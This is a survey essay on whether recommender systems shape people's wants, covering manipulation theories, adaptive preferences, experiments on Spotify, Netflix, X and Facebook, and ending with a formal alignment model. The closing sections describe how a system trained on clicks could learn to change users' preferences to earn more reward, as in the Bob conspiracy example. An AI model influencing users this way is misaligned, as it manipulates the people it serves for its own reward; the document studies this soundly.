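Researchers often defend recommender systems the way Galbraith's opponents defended production. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe the usual justification, in which the system estimates a user's preferences and uses them to recommend things that are good for her. This justifies the system by its effect on her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, and measures that by how far she gets what she prefers. They call the justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related.

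The woman who stays up for another episode may regret it by breakfast. Leila's choices may accurately reflect her preferences, but the system helped produce those preferences. Developers still rely heavily on clicks. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that the dominant measures assume that what users do accurately shows whether they are satisfied.

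A defender might say that these systems know people better than their friends do, or even better than people know themselves. There is some evidence for the first claim. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites an experiment in which a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than friends and family did. The paper also cites evidence that people misjudge how their liking for something will change with repetition, but its own finding is that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

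Even accurate predictions would not answer Khosrowi and Beck's objection. If a system predicts that Leila will like train films, and then shows her so many that she comes to like them, its prediction is just as correct as it would have been if she had liked them all along.

Their criticism applies to only one way of justifying recommender systems. A company could also say that people choose to use its service, or that nobody wants to search through a million films by hand. Saving people time is a benefit whatever one thinks about welfare. The appeal to choice is weaker if the system has also influenced how much people want to keep using it.

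### Adaptive preferences

Wants can also come to match what is available without anyone trying to sell anything. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that depends on what is available. If satisfied wants were all that mattered, fencing off the vineyard would not harm him. Elster contrasted the fox, who never decides to stop wanting grapes, with people who deliberately train themselves to be content with what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

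Martha Nussbaum gives a more serious example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way to live. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a bad measure of how people are doing. She instead proposes a list of things everyone should have a real chance to do or be, such as living in good health. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that feminist scholars have likewise refused to take at face value the preferences about work, care and obedience that people form under inequality.

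That reasoning can easily lead to telling poor women that they don't know their own minds, which Serene Khader warns against in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who eats last and least may badly want more food but have worked out that her children are safest if she keeps her husband's goodwill. Her judgement may be sound even though her options are bad. Khader thinks outsiders who see someone settling for too little should talk to her about it and help improve her options, rather than assume she cannot think for herself.

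Software may have a similar effect. A woman whose feed never mentions the choir two streets away may stop thinking she would enjoy singing, without ever having turned it down. But Khader's warning applies too. A housebound man who says that talking to an AI companion is the best part of his day may well be right, given how little else his day offers. His neighbours would do more good by offering him a lift to the pub than by telling him his preference isn't real.

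### Tests for wrongful influence

Learning a want from other people is normal, and adapting to one's circumstances can be sensible. The method of influence may be what matters. Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including exaggeration, guilt, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. Philosophers have struggled to say what these tactics have in common.

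*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) emphasises hiddenness. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. A person can take an influence into account only if she knows about it, which explains why people often feel used when they discover one afterwards.

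But manipulation is not always hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk repeats Anne Barnhill's case of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had no plans to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but still begins to have doubts.

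Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that someone who gives in to an influence she knows about has either acted on a bad reason, if she could have resisted it, or been coerced, if she could not. That seems strained in Zaire's case, since nobody is forcing her to do anything and the adverts hardly offer her a reason to have a child. Klenk also points out that their view has an odd result. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's flattery, he was not being manipulated, even though the salesman would have said the same words to a buyer who fell for them.

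Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. On his view, ideally our beliefs are true, we desire what we have reason to want, and our emotions fit the situation. In a 1996 paper, he argued that a manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator himself understands them. His later book, *Manipulation* (2025), defends a version he calls the Mistake Account, on which manipulating someone means trying to get her to make a mistake. This account is broad enough to include nagging, which often works by getting people to do what they think they shouldn't.

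Mike is also a problem for Noggle. He sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he is not trying to produce a faulty emotion. One could judge her guilt by the correct standards instead of his, but other cases would remain. Suppose a man agrees that he shouldn't spend the evening drinking. His friends secretly arrange for him to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and he stays at home. He believes nothing false and does what he thinks best, yet he may feel manipulated when he finds out what they did.

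Others say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this standard is too strict. None of the ten tactics it lists completely bypasses a person's reasoning, and someone can think carefully about whether to give in to a friend's nagging.

Manipulators can even depend on their targets to reason well. In a wartime case that Klenk takes from Krstić and Saville, Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. The soldiers know that this is a trick, and the propagandists know this. But the white soldiers may not be sure that the black soldiers see through the offer, and even those without prejudice can work out that some of their comrades will now distrust the black units. The army withdraws those units, as the propagandists wanted.

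Each of the three tests identifies something that can be wrong with an influence, and an influence that fails several is usually worse than one that fails only one. The tests don't separate machines from parents or advertisers, since parents also hide things from their children and play on their guilt. Leila's feed does fairly well on all three. It showed her nothing false, and old locomotives are a reasonable thing to like. The best complaint is that its workings are hidden. She knows that software picks her videos, but she could not easily find out what it had estimated about her or how it used the estimate.

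### Influence that nobody intended

Under most definitions, manipulation is intentional, but nobody at the video company was trying to make Leila like trains. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preference change as an externality of systems that change behaviour, meaning a side effect outside the system's purpose.

Klenk's own account, which treats manipulation as careless influence, comes closer to fitting such cases. On his view, a manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons to do it. The company wanted Leila to watch more and tuned its system for watch time. If it did not care whether this helped her see what was worth watching, it manipulated her into watching, even though the trains were an accident.

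But the account also covers many acts that seem harmless, such as parents distracting a child who is too young to reason with. It can also cover a canteen manager putting the salad at eye level. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. So showing that the company manipulated Leila is not enough to show that it wronged her.

The company might add that some influence is unavoidable, because every feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice) with an analogy. Passengers on a packed underground train can't help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Leila's company is somewhere between him and an ordinary passenger, because it did not aim at the result but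 did choose the target and could have looked into the side effects.

None of this makes Leila's want any better or worse in itself. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr mention "natural force" cases, in which a blind process does to someone what a manipulator would have done. If a lightning strike had given Beth her colleague's devotion to philosophy, it is hard to see why that devotion would be any more hers than it was after the brainwashing. Intent matters for blame, and also because a manipulator who fails, unlike lightning, will try something else. An optimising system is more like the manipulator in that respect, since it keeps adjusting until its target metric rises, even if nobody intends the effect on the user.

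### Value capture

People sometimes adopt a system's target as their own, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words. Then she enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her thinking about what to do. For example, someone buys a step counter for his health and ends up caring about steps, or joins a social network to talk to people and ends up chasing likes.

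The man who took up running on his doctor's advice, and came to love it, gained a new goal. Suppose he then buys a watch that counts how many days in a row he has run. On day 212 he runs on a swollen ankle to keep the count going. He would still say he runs for his health and because he enjoys it, but this run is bad for his health and he isn't enjoying it.

Numbers are attractive because they are clear and make it easy to compare ourselves with others. Nguyen worries that people who adopt them hand over the work of deciding what to value. He draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into rankings of American law schools. Without a ranking, applicants had more reason to ask what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different strengths. Once a magazine ranked the schools in a single list, many applicants accepted its order and tried to get into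 the highest-ranked school they could.

Upbringing also gives people second-hand values, but usually vaguer ones. A child whose parents tell her to be kind has to work out what that means, and can come to disagree with them, whereas a follower count leaves her much less to interpret. Still, a simple target does no harm if a person can stop pursuing it. Nguyen has written a book in praise of games, in which players care intensely about points for an evening and then stop. Companies can also undergo value capture, as when people who set out to make something viewers would love end up working to increase watch time.

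### What could set machine-made wants apart

Hayek relied on competition between producers, on the example of other consumers, and on people's freedom to choose among many offers. Four features of machine influence could weaken these protections:

- A system can target one person. Everyone who opened a magazine in 1958 saw the same advert and could laugh about it together, but Leila's friends may never see what she sees.
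- It can work quickly. Kanwal and Tran suggest that YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, though they offer this as an illustration and did not measure it.
- It can adjust constantly. A poster stays the same when people ignore it, whereas a feed can try something else within seconds.
- A single source can reach millions of people. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, recounts how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 to see whether it could affect their emotions. The measured effect on what they wrote was tiny, but no parent or teacher could have run the experiment.

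Each feature has older counterparts. A mother knows her child far better than any advertiser does and constantly adjusts to him, but she has only a few children and usually cares how their lives go. Television reached millions, but it showed them all the same thing, and broadcasters could not tell who had left the room. A machine can give millions of people the kind of individual attention a mother gives her child, while pursuing a target that may have little to do with their good. The copying that Hayek counted on may protect people less, because the software that influences a person may also select which of her friends' enthusiasms she sees.

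These are reasons to expect that machines could influence wants more strongly than advertising has, and with less to correct them. The strength of that influence is an empirical question, and if it turns out to be weak, Hayek's answer to Galbraith will apply to feeds too. An engineered want would be worse than one a person got from her parents if the influence served someone else's goal at her expense, or if it left her less able to notice and revise its effects. Being engineered by others would not be enough to make it worse.

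### Wants people engineer in themselves

People also engineer their own wants, often because they can predict their own lapses. Kanwal and Tran describe how people tend to plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it is immediately available. Suppose the woman with the late-night episodes counts anything that isn't immediate at 60% of its value. Another episode is worth 7 to her, and being patient with her children in the morning is worth 10. At lunchtime both are in the future and count as 4.2 and 6, so she plans to go to bed. At eleven o'clock the episode counts as 7 and being patient in the morning still counts as 6, so she watches the episode.

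She could set a timer that turns off the internet at half past ten. This is precommitment, which mostly removes the opportunity to act on a want and leaves the want alone. In the classic example, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he still begged to be let go. Appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide change the want itself, so a person who used to think about food all afternoon no longer does.

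The drug gives her no argument for eating less, so it bypasses her reasoning about as thoroughly as anything could. Yet hardly anyone would say she has manipulated herself. She used her reasoning earlier, when she decided she would rather not have the appetite, and the drug carries out that decision. Frankfurt would say she is acting on a second-order desire. For Watson, the drug removes an obstacle between her values and her actions. She also passes the historical tests, since she wanted the change and agreed to how it came about. For Elster, she is unlike the fox because she meant to stop wanting the food.

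Planning one's own wants can still go wrong. Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Comfort may have corrupted him, or he may have learned something, and it isn't obvious whether she should listen to the younger man or the older one. The woman taking the drug, by contrast, can stop and think again, and her appetite will probably return.

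Self-engineering also depends on tools that other people make. Ruth wanted a calmer hobby, but her AI assistant suggested trains. If it had done so because its maker sold the films, Ruth would have decided only that her evenings should change, and the company would have strongly influenced what she came to enjoy.

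## Do recommender systems change what people want, or only what they see?

Hayek's answer to Galbraith depends on producers being unable to determine what people want. Researchers can test whether that is true of recommender systems, and they have run experiments on thousands and sometimes millions of users. But most of these experiments measure what people do, and people may watch different things even if their preferences haven't changed.

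### Four effects and a test

Recommendations can affect what people see, what they choose, what they believe about the options, and what they want. A café that moves the soup to the top of its menu will sell more of it because more customers notice it. If the menu also lists the soup as the cook's favourite, some customers will order it because they now expect it to be good. The café can sell more soup in both ways without anyone becoming fonder of soup. Leila's feed likewise changed what she saw and watched, but we can't tell from that alone whether it gave her a new want.

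A preference shift is a change in what someone wants, not in what they see or believe. To show that recommendations caused one, researchers would have to give a randomly chosen group different recommendations for a while, stop, and then offer everyone the same options and the same information about them. If the two groups still chose differently on average, their wants would differ. The recommendations have to stop first because, while they are running, people may just be picking from what they are shown. If one group knows more about the options, its members may be acting on wants they always had, which is why everyone needs the same information.

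Equal information is hard to arrange because some of it comes only from experience. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) starts from the observation that people often discover what they like by trying it. Perhaps Leila would always have enjoyed watching someone rebuild a boiler but had never had the chance to find out. In that case she learned something about herself from the feed, and her new habit could last for years without her preferences having changed. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting the comparison group watch a fair number of train films too.

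The test also detects only lasting changes, so it misses wants that fade when the recommendations stop, even though these may have been real while they lasted, as cravings are. A lasting change may also be shallow, as when someone acquires a permanent liking for train films but still cares most about the same things.

### Variety on Spotify

Much of the early debate was about whether recommendations narrow people's choices, trapping them in what the writer Eli Pariser called a "filter bubble". Studies of this question had conflicting results. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) mentions one study in which recommendations made sales less varied overall and another in which YouTube's recommendations made viewing more varied.

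Researchers examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying Spotify users in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in space, placing songs close together if people often put them in the same playlist, and measured the variety of a person's listening by how widely their songs were scattered. People listened to a wider range of music when they picked it themselves than when they left the choice to playlists and automated radio stations. Those whose listening became more varied over time also tended to rely less on algorithms over the same period.

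This is only an association. Someone who wants three hours of quiet piano music while she works may turn to an automated playlist because she wants more of the same. Her narrow listening would then explain her use of the algorithm, rather than the reverse.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment that is better evidence of cause. For two weeks in spring 2019, 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries, none of whom had played a podcast on Spotify before, had a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about half of them, software chose the podcasts based mainly on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country. The row disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast.

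Personalized recommendations raised podcast plays per user by 28.9% and the number of users who played any podcast by 36.3%. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried one. Those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening by its Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of her plays in each category, such as comedy or true crime. A listener who divides her time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69, and one who plays nine comedies for every news programme scores 0.33. Among people who played anything, the average score was 11.5% lower with personal recommendations. Personal recommendations also changed who was listening, which makes that comparison a little unfair, but the estimate for people who would have listened either way was almost the same, at 11.3%. While individual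 listening became less varied on average, a measure of how much listeners differed from one another rose by 6%.

Some of the effect appeared in parts of the app that the experiment did not change. Plays that began from a search or a user's own library rose by 10.5% and became slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a hint that recommendations can affect preferences. But a person could notice a podcast on the home screen and search for it later simply because they had learned that it exists, without any change in their preferences.

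They then followed the same users for another two and a half months. The differences between the groups, including in what people searched for, shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. Of the large experiments, this one comes closest to the test, and its result is evidence against a lasting change in what people want. It is imperfect because the amount of podcast promotion on the home screen varied during those months. The gap could also have closed because the comparison group discovered podcasts they liked, rather than because anyone lost interest.

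Two weeks is also a short time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects company experiments in which effects kept growing for months. When the music service Pandora varied how many adverts people heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. When YouTube made its home page more varied, the increase in daily viewers was still growing after four months. These experiments measured use while the changes were still in force, so they are not evidence of new wants, but they do suggest that a two-week experiment could miss slow changes.

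*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real purchase and listening records. Each simulated person took a recommended item with some fixed probability and otherwise chose independently, and the recommender system retrained at intervals on the results. At the end of a run, people who accepted more recommendations could appear to have more varied habits, but each person's variety fell over time whatever their rate of acceptance. This may explain some of the conflict between earlier studies, since comparing heavy and light users at one moment can give the opposite answer to following the same people over time.

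However, the simulation cannot show that real tastes narrow, because the researchers built in a link between past consumption and future choice. Even when a simulated person chose independently, 40% of the items she considered came from those she had already consumed most, and another 40% were generally popular. Researchers would still need to measure how strong that link is in real people.

### What people believe about films

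A recommendation brings an item to someone's attention and also suggests that she will like it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separates these effects with an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films the site rated most suitable into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. The researchers asked the user how good she expected certain films in the second group to be, which brought those films to her attention without recommending them. They left the third group alone.

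Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films they were neither recommended nor asked about, 1.4% of those they had only answered questions about, and 3.0% of those the site recommended. Merely noticing a film therefore made little difference to whether they watched it. Recommendations also made people curious, raising the chance that a user would open a film's information page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

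The survey answers help explain why. People were more likely to watch films they expected to be good and felt sure about. When they were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to see good films all along and changed their minds about which ones were good. They may also have come to want a different kind of film, but the results can be explained without that.

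Aridor and colleagues also found some evidence that watching a film changes what people expect of similar films, but that a recommendation alone does not. Changed beliefs could therefore give people a lasting habit even if their tastes stay the same. Leila, for example, might keep watching restoration films because she enjoyed one and reasonably expects to enjoy the next.

Aridor later worked with Netflix staff to estimate how much of what people watch on Netflix is due to its recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a statistical model to the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. It compares users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't see it recommended, and divides the difference in viewing into three parts.

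Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a certain thriller if Netflix doesn't recommend it, and 3 in 1,000 if it does. For the thriller fans whom Netflix picks out, the chances are 16 and 30 in 1,000. The difference between fans who get the recommendation and average users who don't is 30 − 1 = 29 in 1,000. Of this, 15 is selection, because fans were more likely to watch anyway. Another 2 is exposure, the boost that a recommendation gives an average user. The remaining 12 is targeting, the extra boost from recommending the thriller to people who respond more to the recommendation.

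Selection accounts for an estimated 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. The model also predicts that people would watch 12% less if Netflix recommended only what was popular, and 4% less if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier. These are predictions for systems that Netflix did not try, and most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. But they checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more or less prominent. Its predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

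The 51.3% may include tastes that Netflix helped form, because the model infers people's tastes from what they have watched, which earlier recommendations influenced. If three years of recommendations had led someone to love Korean drama, the model would count that love as selection. Zielnicki and colleagues can estimate the immediate effect of recommendations on viewing, but not whether years of recommendations have changed anyone's tastes.

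### A campaign to send people to bed

Even when a change in behaviour outlasts the recommendations that started it, people's wants may not have changed. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked twenty-eight celebrities to record messages telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it slightly boosted these messages between one and five in the morning in the feeds of a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one message had appeared in her feed.

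*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised use in the small hours by 14.75%, and that use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

The researchers could also see that the platform's recommendations had changed, so these figures alone can't establish that the celebrities had given people a lasting taste for staying up. Games, anime and sport took up more of people's feeds, while books, cars and farming took up less. In general, a subject gained more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of people who liked them. Luo and colleagues conclude that people's reactions to the messages gave the software new information about their tastes, which it then used to choose videos that suited them better.

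People also became more likely to play what the platform offered them, across nearly all subjects. The researchers mostly attribute this to better matching. They cannot rule out that people had grown fonder of the platform, but in that case one might expect them to watch more live broadcasts, and the campaign did not affect live viewing. The main lasting change was probably in what people saw. An experiment that follows people after special recommendations end must therefore check that their ordinary feeds are still alike.

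### Political feeds

Some of the most careful experiments concern politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

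That experiment tested the effect of taking an algorithm away from people who had used it for years, while Gauthier and colleagues studied what happens when people start using one. In 2023, users of X could choose an algorithmic or a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the people in the study were already using the chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the people assigned, 4,965 completed the final survey.

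About 1,200 of them had started on the chronological feed. Switching them to the algorithm moved an index of their attitudes to policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out answers are) in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. People also gave higher priority to issues Republicans tend to stress, such as immigration and crime, and became less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

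The other 3,700 or so had started on the algorithmic feed, and switching it off had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

The researchers suggest that the difference arose because people who switched to the algorithm began to follow different accounts. A browser extension recorded what some participants saw under each setting. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and far fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Among people who switched to it, the share following at least one conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so going back to that feed does not undo the change. This may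 also be why Meta's experiment found no effect.

It is a good explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the researchers never switched the algorithm on for a group of people and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who had not, perhaps in wanting more control over what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, and the difference remained, but they could not adjust for personality.

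The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's political wants changed. Participants answered the final survey while still using their assigned feeds, so the two groups had different information. Opinions about a war or a prosecution depend heavily on what someone believes has happened. The ranking of political priorities is closer to a want, but someone who ranks crime higher may have come to believe that crime is rising without caring any more about safety than before.

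*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes a much larger experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, the platform replaced the personalised feeds of two million users with randomly chosen posts and left the feeds of six million others unchanged. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, mainly abuse of India's Muslim minority. People in the random group saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts overall, but were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts were the most likely to seek out posts that the feed no longer showed them. A survey of over 8,000 users, which could have detected a difference of about five percentage points, found no difference in political attitudes between the groups.

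A month without the algorithm considerably changed what people saw, but apparently not their taste for such posts. Kalra concludes that people's online behaviour mostly reflects tastes they already had. That may be right, but the participants had already used the personalised feed, so the experiment cannot show where those tastes came from. The users most affected also spent more time on other apps, which may have replaced some of what they were missing.

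Other researchers have tried to design better feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that could alter what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to keep their usual feeds or see one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up the feed, a second did the same and also moved insults down, and a third added articles from reliable news organisations. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts that people in both parties were likely to value.

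Taken together, the five feeds reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. This is small, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year. People spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

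This shows that a feed can slightly change how people feel about their opponents, an effect that neither Meta's experiment nor the one on X found. The difference may be that Stray and colleagues chose posts to produce this effect, instead of comparing two feeds that platforms already offered. But their last survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so no one checked whether the feeling lasted once the old feeds returned. A person who feels slightly warmer towards the other party may simply have learned that its supporters are more reasonable than she thought.

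### Looking for new tastes directly

A few smaller studies have tried to measure changes in taste. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked Spotify users to pick an unfamiliar genre and explore it with playlists over six weeks. Of the 338 people they studied, 251 completed all four sessions. By the end, their most-played songs had moved slightly closer to the genre they had picked.

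Every participant used the exploration tool, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The researchers had also told people to listen to the playlists, which could have changed their most-played songs without changing their tastes. The comparison between randomly assigned first playlists is more informative. People who began with a playlist typical of the genre moved further towards that genre than people whose first playlist stayed close to their existing tastes. But all the participants resemble Ruth more than Leila, because they chose how they wanted their tastes to change.

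In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner asked people which of twelve news topics they liked, and asked again 48 hours later. Among the 166 who returned, preferences had not changed significantly. But participants answered the second time before they saw the personalised feed, so the result doesn't show whether the feed changed their preferences.

### Which effects are established

The table grades each study by how close it came to the test for changed wants.

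| Study | Main effect | Did researchers measure it after the recommendations stopped? | Evidence about wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | More podcast listening, less variety per person | Yes, for two and a half months | Against a lasting change, after two weeks of exposure |
| Anderson and colleagues | Less variety in algorithmic listening | No | None, because the cause is unclear |
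| Aridor and colleagues | Changed beliefs about films, and more viewing | No | Beliefs could explain the choices |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | More viewing, mostly through targeting | No | None, because the model infers tastes from past viewing |
| Luo and colleagues | More late-night use | Yes, but ordinary feeds had also changed | Weak |
| Kalra | Fewer views of toxic posts | The experiment itself removed personalisation | Existing tastes lasted at least a month |
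| Gauthier and colleagues | More conservative attitudes | No | Unclear, because information differed |
| Stray and colleagues | Slightly less hostility between parties | No | Unclear, because information differed |
| Liang and Willemsen | Most-played songs closer to a chosen genre | No | Weak |
| Kasangu and colleagues | No change in preferred topics | No, they asked before the personalised feed began | None |

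There is strong experimental evidence that recommendations change what people see and choose, and good evidence from MovieLens that they change what people believe about the options. We can still only infer that they cause lasting changes in what people want. The inference is plausible because people acquire many of their tastes from what they happen to come across, as Hayek said of literature, and feeds now determine much of what people come across. No experiment reviewed here kept people on different feeds for years and then gave them equal options and information, so the lack of direct evidence is only a weak reason to think the effect is absent.

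Even less is known about whether feeds change what people want from their lives, such as how much they care about their work, their friends or being good parents. None of these experiments tested this, and no other published experiment on feeds appears to have done so. Researchers do have ways to ask people about their values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values to let people say which values they want their feeds to reflect. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people produced feeds that matched their values. But the researchers used those values to design the feeds, and did not test whether using a feed over time changes them.

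## Would a system trained to satisfy people learn to change what they want?

The field experiments on feeds don't settle whether recommendations change what people want, but in *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a theoretical reason to expect that some would. He argued that software trained to win clicks would do better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by learning what they like and showing them that. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising.

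Suppose that each evening a woman is equally likely to be in the mood for cookery, football or trains, and clicks only on a video that suits her mood. A system that can't tell which mood she is in gets a click one evening in three. If a few months of train videos left her in the mood for trains nine evenings in ten, the system could show her trains every evening and get a click on 90% of them. It would get more clicks even if she liked trains no more than she used to like football. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the same training might push people towards extremes.

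A system can learn to change what people want without understanding them or meaning them any harm. Russell, quoted in Ashton and Franklin (2022), describes the algorithm as learning to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to get more reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. An influence incentive exists when changing the user is part of the best strategy.

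Russell's argument depends on three conditions: recommendations can change people's preferences, people with some preferences click more than people with others, and training rewards later clicks as well as the next one. If training rewards only the next click, a system gets no reward for changing someone in a way that leads to more clicks next month. It may still change people by accident, as Leila's feed may have done.

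### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned the argument into mathematics, with Russell as one of the co-authors. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. In their version, the score also depends on the person, and the person can change. The model has five parts:

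- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, and *s* is one of them.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and θ is one of them. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she would score the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system, and *a* is one of them.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to state θ′, if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ.
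- *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person would give in cognitive state θ to the system's taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in *s*′.

A change in θ does not always mean that the person's preferences have shifted, since they may only have eaten breakfast or learned that a bridge is closed.

A person in one cognitive state can also score what happens to her in another. A man who is sober on Monday can have a firm view about whether anyone should pour him a fourth whisky on Friday, and on Friday he may disagree. The system's designers must therefore choose which scores to add up. Formally, they choose a function *U*(ξ), which gives a total to each possible course of events ξ. The system then looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total.

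One natural choice is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Over a horizon of *H* steps, numbered *t* = 0 to *H* − 1, the total is Σ *R*(θₜ; *sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*). Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Long-horizon recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximise it, because each click reflects the person's preferences when she clicks.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

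In the paper's main example, Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and 100 in his influenced state.

If the system influences Bob at every step, the first step contributes −100 and each later one contributes 100, so the total over *H* steps is −100 + 100(*H* − 1). Doing nothing contributes 10 a step, or 10*H* in total. The figure of 10 comes from the paper's appendix, which gives it for a mathematically identical example.

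| Steps (*H*) | Influence Bob at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

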